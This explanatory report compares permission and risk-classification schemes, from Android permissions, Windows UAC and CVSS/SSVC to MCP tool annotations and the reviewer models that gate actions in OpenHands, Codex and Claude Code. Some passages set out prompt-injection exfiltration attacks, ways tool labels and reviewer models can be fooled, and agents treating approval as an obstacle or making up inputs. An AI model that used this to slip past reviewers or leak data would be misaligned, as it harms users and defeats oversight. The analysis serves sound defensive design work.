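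If a system asks for permission only once, the first answer has to cover later requests. In one study, participants returned their phones and then looked at screenshots from moments when apps had made sensitive requests. They wanted to block 35% of those requests. If the system had asked once per app and permission, a person's first answer would have matched their later one only 51% of the time. Asking separately for when the app was visible and when it wasn't would have raised this to 84%. People were less willing to share their location with an app they weren't using.

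Android's levels depend on the type of data an app wants, but in a study of 36 people, this was a poor guide to what they would refuse. For requests made while the phone was in use, the best-fitting statistical model included the person, the app and the app's visibility, and adding the type of permission didn't improve it. Type mattered more when the screen was off. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants didn't have to live with an app that stopped working, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real prompts.

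Later versions of Android offer the distinction that participants wanted. Since Android 10, users can allow location access only while they are using an app, and Android 11 added the option to allow it once. A programmer who approves an agent's push to a shared branch and turns off later prompts assumes that future pushes will be equally acceptable. The Android results suggest that the system should record the circumstances of such an approval, not just the form of the command.

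### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft introduced User Account Control with Windows Vista in 2007. As ITPro Today's *Windows 7 Feature Focus* explains, the company divided every Windows task into those that need administrator rights and those that don't. Most home users had administrator accounts, so before Vista any program they ran could change the whole system. In Vista, programs ran with ordinary rights even for an administrator, and Windows asked the user before granting more. It dimmed the screen while asking, so that malicious software couldn't imitate the prompt or click on it.

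In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Fathi says the prompts were meant to tell users about changes to the system and to push developers to write software that didn't need administrator rights. The second aim is unusual for a warning. The prompts annoyed a program's customers, which gave its developer a reason to change the program.

Microsoft's data on that aim are encouraging. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered prompts. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, with each session ending when the user logged off or after a day at most. Better software explains only part of these declines, since people also install fewer programs as a computer gets older. The figures cover only customers who agreed to send data. Windows itself still accounted for about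 40% of all prompts.

The prompts were less effective at informing people. Home administrators approved 89% of them in Vista and 91% after its first major update. As with the approvals in Claude Code, these rates alone don't prove carelessness, but Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. In a Microsoft laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts that showed the program's publisher and where the file came from, 83% could give specific reasons. Fathi gives no sample sizes, but the difference is large, and the redesign required no new risk levels.

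In Vista, users could effectively choose only between all the prompts and none. Windows 7, released in 2009, replaced this choice with a slider. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes its four settings:

| Setting | A program changes the system | The user changes a Windows setting |
|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Prompt | Prompt |
| Notify about programs (the default) | Prompt | No prompt |
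| Notify about programs, without dimming | Prompt on the normal screen | No prompt |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt |

The User Account Control slider in Windows 7 has four positions but only three policies for when to ask, because the two middle settings differ only in how the prompt appears. The new policy depends on who seems to be making the change. Windows doesn't ask when a user opens a control panel and changes a setting, because the prompt would tell them nothing new. Windows 7 also stopped asking about some routine tasks, such as installing updates from Microsoft's own update service, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista, as DV Hardware's *Microsoft* (2009) reported.

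DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a trial Microsoft ran before releasing Windows 7, in which half of the users had the strictest setting, "always notify", and half had the new default. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 1 session in 7 under the strict setting and 1 in 24 under the default. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how many computers picked up malicious software.

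This is one of the few direct comparisons of two prompting policies in ordinary software, and it supports asking less often. But DeVaan doesn't report how many people took part or how many infections occurred. If infections were rare, the trial could easily have missed a difference. Both groups also still received prompts when a program tried to install itself, which is when DeVaan thinks the feature helps most.

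Under the default setting, Windows couldn't always distinguish a person changing a setting from a program imitating one, a weakness the trial wasn't designed to find. In early 2009, testers showed that a malicious program could send keystrokes to the control panel to switch off the prompts without triggering one. DeVaan replied that the program would already have to be running on the computer, and that User Account Control was "not a security boundary", meaning that Microsoft didn't promise it would stop an attacker.

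Many readers objected that they wanted only one additional prompt, for changing the level of protection. This would have added almost no interruptions, since people rarely change that setting. Microsoft soon gave way, and the finished version of Windows 7 showed a prompt before lowering the level. The equivalent for an agent is editing its own permission file, which looks like any other file edit but affects every later decision.

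Windows 10 and 11 kept the four settings. In 2024 Microsoft announced a stricter alternative for Windows 11, called administrator protection, which it designed as a security boundary. Users must prove their identity before a program gets administrator rights. Tasks are still divided into ordinary and administrative ones.

### Severity scores and decisions

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Classifying them differs from classifying actions because the flaw already exists, and security teams are deciding how quickly to fix it. But these teams also get more warnings than they can examine, and many have used a graded scale to choose which ones to examine.

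The ten-point severity scores mentioned earlier come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers questions such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage an attack could do to the system's data, and a formula turns the answers into a score. A score of zero has its own label. Scores above zero are low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9, and critical from 9.0. Many organisations use these levels to set deadlines for repairs.

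Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to avoid some of the problems with this practice. They had criticised the scoring system in an earlier paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, objecting, among other things, that the formula assigns numbers to verbal ratings such as "low" and "high" and combines them without adequate justification. Multiplying the ranks in a risk matrix has the same fault.

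CERT/CC also objected to treating severity as priority. A technically severe flaw may be less urgent if no attacker is using it and the affected program does nothing important. A moderate flaw in a hospital's main system may need attention the same day if attackers are already exploiting it. *Blueprint*, a report from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, supports CERT/CC's case for decisions over scores, as it found no clear guidelines for turning scores into decisions.

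SSVC replaces the formula with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a named response. In CISA's version, analysts ask whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control of the affected software. They then consider how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on that software. The four outcomes described earlier, from Track to Act, are increasingly urgent. Attend means fixing the flaw ahead of the standard schedule, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved.

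Suppose a flaw would let attackers automatically take full control of a program that is essential to an organisation. CISA's tree leads to Attend if nobody has yet published or used a way to exploit the flaw, and to Act once attackers begin exploiting it. A scale based only on the flaw's basic technical severity would give it the same level in both cases.

Different organisations can also use different decision trees. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), the second version of the method, separates the developers who write a repair from the organisations that install it. These groups face different decisions about the same flaw, so a single severity level isn't enough to guide both. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* also advises organisations whose missions differ from CISA's to consider other trees.

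Defenders of CVSS, including FOSSA, a company that sells software for managing open-source code, reply that critics are blaming it for the way people use it. The familiar score covers only the basic technical severity of a flaw. Answers to optional questions about current threats and the organisation's own computers can raise or lower the score, but FOSSA says most users ignore these questions. It considers version 4.0, published in 2023, much better at handling them. That version names scores according to which groups of questions the analyst has answered, so readers can see when a score includes only basic severity.

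The reply is fair to the design of CVSS, but the practical problem remains. A published score is easy to copy into a repair policy, while answering the optional questions takes work that the publisher can't do for every organisation. Even a complete score needs a rule that connects it to a deadline. SSVC includes that rule, but it also needs local information, and its designers have to decide in advance which combinations of answers justify urgent action. If they decide badly, the decision tree would give clear but wrong instructions.

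The two systems are now often used together. Radical Notion's *What is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?* describes SSVC as "not exactly" a replacement for CVSS. CISA's Vulnrichment programme adds SSVC information to public records of software flaws. This can include whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Each organisation still has to work out how much it depends on the affected software before it can get an answer from the tree.

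## What can a tool declare about its own side effects?

HTTP's classes work because every request names one of a few standard methods, but AI agents' tools have no such shared list. One company may call a tool `update_record` and another call a similar one `sync`, and neither name shows what the tool changes or destroys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author declare these effects in a standard form.

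Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as GitHub's server for reading and changing code repositories. A client is the application that runs the agent, such as ChatGPT or the code editor VS Code. The server gives the client a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and inputs. Since March 2025, the list can also include annotations, which describe how a tool behaves.

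### Four hints and their defaults

Apart from a display title, the annotations are four yes-or-no hints, which the schema published by Model Context Protocol (2025) defines as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
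| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only, since a read-only tool changes nothing. The four hints therefore allow ten meaningful combinations instead of sixteen: two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

All four hints are optional, and each default is the more dangerous answer. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Forgetting a label therefore can't make a tool look safer than it is. With the opposite defaults, an unlabelled deletion tool would look harmless, and an agent might run it without asking. The defaults also cause unnecessary prompts for harmless unlabelled tools, such as a search function.

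That drawback gives authors a reason to label their tools, but Dumbris reports in *MCP Tool Annotations* that most servers still lack labels. Until May 2026, only one of the 18 tools on even the project's example server had labels. A maintainer, olaservo (2026), then labelled the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

Some clients also ignore the defaults. Nuri (2025, last updated October 2026) found in the guide *MCP Tool Annotations* that VS Code asked users to review a tool's output only if the tool's author had explicitly set the open-world hint to true. Output from an unlabelled tool skipped this check, although the default should have triggered it.

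### Labelling the five actions

The five running examples could have these labels, assuming a separate tool for each action:

| Action | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Yes | – | – | No |
| Edit a project file | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Install a package | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Push to a shared branch | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a shared database table | No | Yes | Yes | No |

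The edit here saves a complete new version of the file, so saving it again has no further effect. It counts as destructive because the schema reserves "not destructive" for tools that only add things, and an edit replaces the old text. The edit therefore gets the same labels as deleting a shared database table.

OpenAI's *Define tools*, a guide for tool authors, defines destructive tools more narrowly, as those whose results can be irreversible or difficult to reverse. By that definition the edit isn't destructive, because version control keeps the old text. In the session of 100 calls described earlier, a client that warned about every destructive call would show 26 warnings under the schema's definition and one under OpenAI's.

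Authors disagree even more about what counts as an open world. The Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that "external" could mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond a company's network. Outreach, a software company, labels all its tools open-world in *Tool Annotations* because they contact its own servers. Nuri, who develops a server for managing Kubernetes computer clusters, also labels a tool open-world for contacting the cluster, but notes that OpenAI doesn't count a private workspace as open-world just because another company hosts it. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the open-world label for a push to a company's private repository would change from "yes" to "no".

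Even so, the hints preserve differences that a single scale loses. The package install was medium and the table deletion high on the three-level scheme. On the hints, neither is simply worse, because the deletion destroys data but stays within systems the user controls, while the install destroys nothing but brings in code from strangers. A client could show the user what the deletion will remove, and check where the package comes from. It could also safely repeat either call after a lost connection, which it couldn't work out from "medium" or "high". A deletion that is safe to repeat can still do serious harm, as with HTTP's DELETE method.

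The hints don't record how much harm a tool can do. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a company's customer records get the same labels. Counting the hint values that indicate danger doesn't give graded levels either, because the edit, the install, the push and the deletion each have two. To treat the deletion more strictly, a client needs other information, such as the database named in the call.

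The labels also apply to a whole tool rather than to a single call. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a file manager that can both read and delete. Its labels have to cover its worst use, so the client asks for confirmation even when the agent is only reading. Morrow proposes that the client send the intended arguments to the server before the call, and that the server reply with labels for that call alone. One reviewer asked what should happen if the reply also changed the inputs the tool accepts, which could invalidate the arguments the client had just sent.

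Nuri and OpenAI recommend splitting such a tool into separate tools for reading and writing. This requires no change to the protocol, but it doesn't help with a shell, because nobody can make a separate tool for every possible command.

### Labels from untrusted servers

The protocol doesn't check whether the hints are true. An author can mistakenly label a tool read-only when it deletes files, or do so deliberately to avoid a prompt. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered while reviewing the original proposal what clients could do with the hints if they couldn't trust them, though he thought trustworthy hints would be very useful. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

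The defaults strengthen Hosmer's argument. Each default is the worst case, so the only labels that change the behaviour of a client that follows the defaults are those that make a tool look safer. These are also the labels a dishonest author would want to fake. If the client ignores them, the user sees some extra prompts but loses no protection.

As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client may also rely on some servers' hints more than others'. The Model Context Protocol blog has since argued that titles are useful even from untrusted servers, since the worst result is a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk, because a person who sees an approval prompt for a tool titled "List files" may approve it without checking what it does.

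The compromise doesn't settle which servers deserve trust. Most clients trust any server the user chooses to install, and they trust a stranger's download as much as a company's internal server. Directories of approved servers add another check. According to Nuri, Anthropic and OpenAI both require hints before they list a server, and directories reject servers whose hints don't match their tools.

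A server can also change after someone has approved it. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a fixed copy of the approved tool definitions for business customers until an administrator reviews an update. This stops a developer from changing a label unnoticed, but the developer can still change the code behind the tool without changing the label.

### GitHub's read-only mode

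Trust is less of a problem when the people who write the labels also enforce them. GitHub describes a read-only mode for its server, in which an agent can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. Code reproduced in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* shows that the server removes every tool that lacks a read-only label, including tools with no labels at all. The client doesn't have to check the labels, because the agent has no writing tools to call. A tool that GitHub had wrongly labelled read-only would still get through.

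About 17% of users turn on this read-only mode, a figure that Dumbris traces to Morrow. The figure is hard to interpret because many people presumably use the server to have an agent open pull requests, and others may not know that the mode exists. Most users don't choose a strict read-only rule, but they might accept something milder, such as a prompt before each write.

Nuri's Kubernetes server offers two filters, one that hides destructive tools and one that hides every tool that writes. In a test with 23 tools, the first filter left 17 and the second left 15. The difference is two tools, one that starts a program and one that installs software, which change the cluster without being destructive. The choice of filter therefore affects only these two tools, though an agent might call them often.

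Both filters control only the server's own tools. One of the server's read-only tools returns the user's settings, including login credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could use those credentials to change the cluster directly. Nuri recommends limiting what the credentials permit.

### Does the hint change what a client does?

MCP's maintainers ask what a client would do with each proposed hint. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, commented on an early draft of a proposal for new annotations that "It's not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently". Extra risk levels can be tested the same way, by asking whether a client would behave differently because of them.

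In principle, the four existing hints pass the test. A client can skip the prompt for a read-only tool, show a warning for a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check an open-world tool's output for untrusted text. But Nuri found that no client acted on the idempotent hint by default, and that most used the read-only hint to skip prompts. Several, including Claude and the programming agent Codex, also used the destructive hint to decide when to prompt. The documentation for three other programming tools, Cursor, Windsurf and Zed, mentioned no use of annotations. MCP's attribute scheme allows ten combinations, but many clients use it mainly to separate reading from writing.

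The read-only hint can also save time. Codex runs several read-only calls at once, because calls that change nothing can't interfere with one another. A tool wrongly labeled read-only could therefore cause conflicting writes as well as a missing prompt.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a simple version of the read-or-write rule. ChatGPT treats any tool without the read-only hint as a write, and by default it asks the user to confirm each write. The user can choose to have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's help page for business customers describes a more flexible rule, under which whether ChatGPT asks depends on the app's permissions, the context of the action and its potential impact. ChatGPT may block some especially risky actions without asking.

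VS Code is also moving away from tying approval prompts directly to hints. In its older system for running agents, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, the read-only hint affects whether the editor prompts the user before a call, and the open-world hint affects whether it prompts the user about the result. For the replacement, VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns developers not to assume that a read-only label bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". Approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and earlier approvals.

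These changes fit another of the maintainers' questions, whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the label being true, the maintainers want something to enforce it, such as a sandbox that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. They also suggest that a company running both the client and the server test a new label in a private field, which requires no change to the standard.

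### When reading is dangerous

Reading can be part of an attack, so it may not be safe for a client to skip prompts for read-only tools. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger, as with the email search tool mentioned earlier, comes from combining three capabilities: reading private data, reading text that an attacker could have written, and communicating with the outside world. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions planted in the text they read, so an attacker who controls one email or web page can tell the agent to find private data and send it out.

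GitHub's server once provided all three capabilities by itself. An attacker could post an issue in a public repository, where anyone can report a problem. An agent that read the issue might follow instructions hidden in it, open the user's private repositories and reveal their contents in a pull request. Users can create the same danger by combining tools from different servers. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code.

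An attack can succeed even when every tool is read-only. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads email, one that reads files and one that fetches web pages. An attacker's email tells the agent to read a file of passwords and then fetch a page from the attacker's website, with a password added to the address. None of the three tools modifies anything, so a read-only label would be accurate for each. A client that runs read-only tools without asking the user would allow the theft.

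The open-world hint might draw attention to the web request, but as Dumbris points out, it doesn't separate tools that bring in untrusted text from tools that can send data out. No existing hint marks access to private data. A client therefore can't tell from the hints alone whether a session has all three capabilities that Willison describes.

A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested tracking the session instead of judging each tool. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the client would treat the session as tainted and block any later action that could send data out, or ask the user about it first. In the email example, the client would ask the user just before the password left the computer.

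Such a rule could produce many prompts. A programming agent often reads documentation on the web and follows links to more, so its session would soon be tainted and every later page could need approval. Asking for approval only when the agent has also read private data would help in some sessions, but a programmer's agent usually works with private code from the start. The rule would probably work better if the client allowed requests to a list of known websites without a prompt.

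Another approach is to limit what the agent reads. GitHub (2025) describes a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, in which the server withholds content written by people who aren't allowed to push changes. This would stop strangers' issues from reaching the agent, including bug reports that a maintainer may want it to read.

Willison doubts that products for detecting such attacks are a good enough defence, because an attacker can keep trying even against one that catches 95% of them. He advises users never to combine the three capabilities. That is safer than relying on labels, but it rules out many useful agents, including one that answers email using private documents.

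### Proposals for richer labels

By March 2026 developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or similar features. Three would each add one hint, marking unsafe output, secrets or trust. A broader proposal on trust and sensitivity, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label call results as well as tools. A search could then mark one result as private and another as coming from an outsider. The labels would last for the rest of the session, and the session's sensitivity could rise but never fall. This would give clients much of the information they need to spot a dangerous combination, but a long session would tend to end at its highest level of sensitivity.

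Dumbris describes ideas for further hints that would separate risks the current ones merge. One would mark tools that can send data out, and another would mark those that handle sensitive data. A third would record whether an action is reversible. Moving a file to the trash, for example, removes it from its folder but lets the user restore it. With the third hint, a client could distinguish the file edit from the table deletion even under the schema's broad definition of "destructive".

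An interest group now reviews these ideas. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, names Morrow and Reichel as the group's leaders and lists four active draft proposals, including Morrow's plan for labelling individual calls. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The version released in July 2026 kept the same four hints and defaults. Nuri found in October that none of the proposals had been accepted, and in late November the Model Context Protocol site still listed the same open questions, including whether to have "a few well-defined hints" or a richer vocabulary.

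Progress is slow partly because MCP's users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and prefer sandboxes, so they have little use for more labels. Businesses want more detailed labels for their own rules, such as one that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Morrow calls this a "schism" between "autonomy maximalists" and companies adopting AI.

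The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A sandbox can stop an agent from contacting unknown websites regardless of how tools are labeled, but it can't determine whether a permitted database call will read a table or delete it. A truthful label provides that information, and businesses can often verify the labels on servers they run themselves.

Dumbris also describes a vicious circle in which authors don't label their tools because many clients ignore the labels, and client developers don't build features around labels that most servers lack. The directories' new requirements may help break this circle by giving authors a reason to label tools even if no client yet uses every hint.

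## How do current agents turn risk classes into decisions?

A tool's labels describe what it can do, but the application running the agent still has to decide how to handle each call. Three programming agents make this decision in different ways. OpenHands compares a risk level with a threshold. OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox and can send the rest to a reviewer model. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a reviewer model for every action that simpler rules don't settle.

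### Labels and a threshold in OpenHands

In OpenHands, the agent normally labels the risk of its own actions. OpenHands' *Security* explains that the toolkit adds a `security_risk` field to the inputs of tools that can change something, and the agent fills it in as it writes the call. To clear a temporary folder, for example, it might write the command `rm -rf /tmp/cache` and the label HIGH. The standard analyser only reads this label, so the check needs no second model and adds no delay. One line in the toolkit's guide mentions a separate model, but its programming reference also says the label comes from the model that generates the action.

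| Level | Meaning | Examples | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Changes nothing | Reading or searching files | Run |
| MEDIUM | Changes the user's data | Editing files, calling web services | Run |
| HIGH | Dangerous operation | Deleting files, running system commands | Ask |
| UNKNOWN | Not analysed, or unclear | Complex or ambiguous commands | Ask |

In OpenHands, the agent's prompt explains how to choose a risk level, and developers can replace those instructions. A sample replacement from OpenHands puts package installs at MEDIUM but network access at HIGH. Most installs download something, so both rules apply and the agent has to choose between them. A git push is just as unclear, because it resembles a call to a web service, which is normally MEDIUM, but it also sends data to an outside party, which the sample raises to HIGH.

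By default, the system asks for approval of any action labeled HIGH or above. The file read and the edit run without approval, the table deletion needs it, and the install and the push depend on the agent's label. Lowering the threshold to MEDIUM would make the system ask about both, but also about every edit. The earlier three-level scale put version-controlled edits in the lowest level, so a user could review installs and pushes without reviewing edits. An OpenHands developer who wants that policy has to rewrite the instructions as well as lower the threshold.

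OpenHands does not rank UNKNOWN against the other risk levels, and it raises an error if a program tries to compare them. It treats a missing label as UNKNOWN. A separate setting, on by default, makes the system ask for confirmation before running UNKNOWN actions. With that setting off, even at the strictest threshold, LOW, the system asks before a labelled file read but runs an unassessed action without asking.

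Because a model can misjudge its own command, OpenHands also offers analysers that apply fixed rules, such as a search for known destructive commands. These rules check only the text that will run, so an agent that lists a folder while reasoning that it should avoid `rm -rf` doesn't trigger them. When analysers disagree, OpenHands uses the highest level rather than an average, because the analysers examine the same input and so aren't independent.

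If one analyser returns LOW and another returns UNKNOWN, the combined result is LOW and the action runs, unless the developer has set any UNKNOWN to trigger a prompt.

Another analyser gets a numerical score from an outside service, Gray Swan, and converts it into a level. The threshold then reduces the level to one of two responses, running the action or asking the user. The analysers can't refuse an action outright, so a developer who wants that needs a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does. If the user rejects an action, the developer's program can tell the agent why so that it can try something safer.

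### The sandbox in Codex

Codex first checks where an action takes effect, not how dangerous it is. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which the agent can read files, edit the project and run commands there, but has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, and any action within them runs without review, even a command that deletes a project file.

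The sandbox partly accounts for reversibility. At startup, Codex recommends this arrangement only for folders under version control, and a read-only mode for others. It also makes the `.git` folder, where version control keeps its history, read-only by default, so an agent that damages a project file can't also erase the saved versions from inside the sandbox.

The read and the edit stay inside the sandbox. Installing a package usually requires a download, pushing requires a connection to the server that holds the shared branch, and the shared database is normally on another computer. Checking whether an action needs network access therefore separates these three actions from the read and the edit. This gives the same result as setting the threshold at medium on the earlier three-level scale, but without assigning risk levels.

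Organisations can adjust this boundary. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally with rules that allow common harmless commands outside the sandbox and block or require approval for specific dangerous ones. Its network policy allows expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends changing the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

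In the May documentation, requests to cross the boundary went to the user unless the user had turned on Auto-review, which sends most of them to a separate reviewer model. One reason to separate the roles, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, is that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. OpenHands uses one model for both jobs, which saves the cost of running a second.

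The reviewer gets a shortened transcript and the exact action awaiting approval. The transcript normally includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only tools, but rarely does, according to OpenAI.

### Danger and authorisation

Codex's reviewer judges both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. The policy that OpenAI describes combines the two:

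| Risk level | User clearly authorised it | User did not clearly authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | Allow |
| Medium | Allow | Allow |
| High | Allow | Deny |
| Critical | Deny | Deny |

An organisation's own rules can forbid actions that the table would allow. Otherwise, authorisation matters only for actions rated high-risk. For example, if the reviewer rates deleting a shared database table as high-risk, the agent can delete it if the user asked for that, but not if the agent decided on its own to tidy up the database.

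An early version of the reviewer's prompt mixed the two judgements. The reviewer had to rate each action low, medium or high and give it a score from 0 to 100, with 80 or more for actions that would clearly cause major destruction or leak sensitive data. But it also had to rate an action low or medium if the user had approved it after learning of the specific risk. A "low" rating could therefore mean that an action was harmless, or that it was dangerous but the user had knowingly approved it.

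The May documentation instead describes a risk level and a separate assessment of authorisation, and the Codex app can show both. A deletion that the user authorised can now run and still be rated high-risk. This helps an auditor find every dangerous action, including those that users requested.

The number of authorisation grades also limits how many risk levels can affect the decision. With two grades and two responses, only three risk classes are useful: actions the system always allows, actions it allows only with authorisation, and actions it never allows. Codex has four levels, so its low and medium levels could merge without changing the basic rule. Each additional grade of authorisation could have its own threshold and make use of one more risk level, as with users who have different thresholds.

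In the cost model, a clear request usually lowers p, the probability that the action is harmful, without changing the loss H. In the earlier example, the table deletion had a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so its expected loss was $2,000, far more than the $49 cost of blocking it. If the user names the exact table and this lowers the probability to 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $10. Allowing the deletion is then cheaper than blocking it, although a mistake would still cost $100,000.

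A user's request lowers the probability of some harms more than others. If a user asks for a package by name, the agent is less likely to install something unwanted, but the package is no less likely to contain malicious code. A reviewer that gives too much weight to the request could approve the install for the wrong reason.

### Claude Code's order of decisions

Claude Code's auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, and the first step that applies decides. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the main steps are:

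1. The user's own rules allow, block or require a prompt for the actions they match.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project run, apart from edits to certain protected files. The first read outside the project triggers a prompt.
3. A reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides about nearly everything else.

Auto mode suspends some of the user's rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because it would let the agent run almost anything without review. A rule that allows only `npm test` stays in force. A few extreme commands follow a separate procedure. For example, no allow rule can approve `rm -rf /`, which would try to delete everything on the computer.

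Anthropic designed the reviewer to work in two stages to save time. In the first, it gives a quick yes-or-no answer under instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage considers the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The second stage clears many false alarms but also lets through a few more dangerous actions. Neither stage has to give the action a risk level.

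Anthropic's original reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for its own action, and left out the tools' results because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, which give it more evidence but also more text that could mislead it.

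Because the reviewer doesn't see the results, it can't tell whether an agent cancelling a job by its number got that number from a real search or made it up. Claude Code itself now gathers some facts for the reviewer. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes in version control, it checks whether there are any. Anthropic has also added a check on whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination.

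### Rules that a request can override

The reviewer applies several kinds of rules, all written in ordinary prose. One kind, which Anthropic calls "soft deny", blocks destructive actions such as force-pushes and production deployments, but an exception or an explicit request can override it. Exceptions cover routine cases, such as installing a package that the project already lists.

A request has to be specific to authorise a dangerous action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so saying only that the agent may force-push isn't enough. The approval normally covers one action, unless the user grants standing permission.

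Users can also forbid actions that the rules would allow. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent thinks the reason for it no longer applies. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so Claude Code may lose it when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

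This means that the user may have requested an action, forbidden it or never mentioned it. If the user never mentioned it, whether it runs depends on how dangerous it is. For example, the agent may push to the project's own repository but may not delete a database it didn't create.

### Categories that are never approved

"Hard deny" rules block an action even if the user explicitly requests it. Claude Code has one built-in hard deny rule, which blocks data exfiltration (sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to an outside party that shouldn't have it). To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules.

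Refusing a direct request is easier to justify when the harm is permanent and the user has another way to act. Nobody can take back a leaked password, but a user whose upload is wrongly blocked can run it themselves and loses only the time that takes. In the cost model, H is large and B is small.

Codex refuses any action that its reviewer model rates as critical, whatever kind of harm it involves, while Claude Code refuses a named category of actions without placing it on a scale. A category is easier to explain to users, but a model still has to decide whether a particular upload belongs in it. Both systems rely on reviewer models that can misjudge an action, so neither rule guarantees that every forbidden action will be stopped.

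Claude Code's permission rules let an administrator forbid particular tools or commands, which the software blocks before they reach the reviewer. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement, but they cover only the patterns the administrator has written down.

Claude Code's reviewer therefore has the same three classes as the simplified Codex rule. It always blocks actions covered by hard denies, blocks some others unless the user requested them, and lets the rest run. For the middle class, Chen and colleagues' guard model asks the user a question, while Claude Code and Codex check what the user has already said.

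### After a block

A block doesn't normally end the task. Claude Code and Codex both give the agent the reason for the refusal and instruct it to find a safer approach, not another route to the same result. In Claude Code, the reason is usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". In Codex, the reviewer writes an explanation. If no safer alternative exists, the Codex agent should stop and ask the user.

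Repeated blocks bring the user back in:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on blocks in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | 20 in a session |
| Response at the limit | Stops the current turn | Returns to approval prompts |

In Claude Code, approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. This works only if someone is there to answer. In the original design, an unattended session ended at the limit, but according to the current manual, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues its other work.

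The user can also overturn a single block. In Codex, the user can select an action from a list of recent denials to retry it. The approval covers only that exact action, which goes back through the reviewer. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code has a similar list, and selecting an action tells the agent that it may try again.

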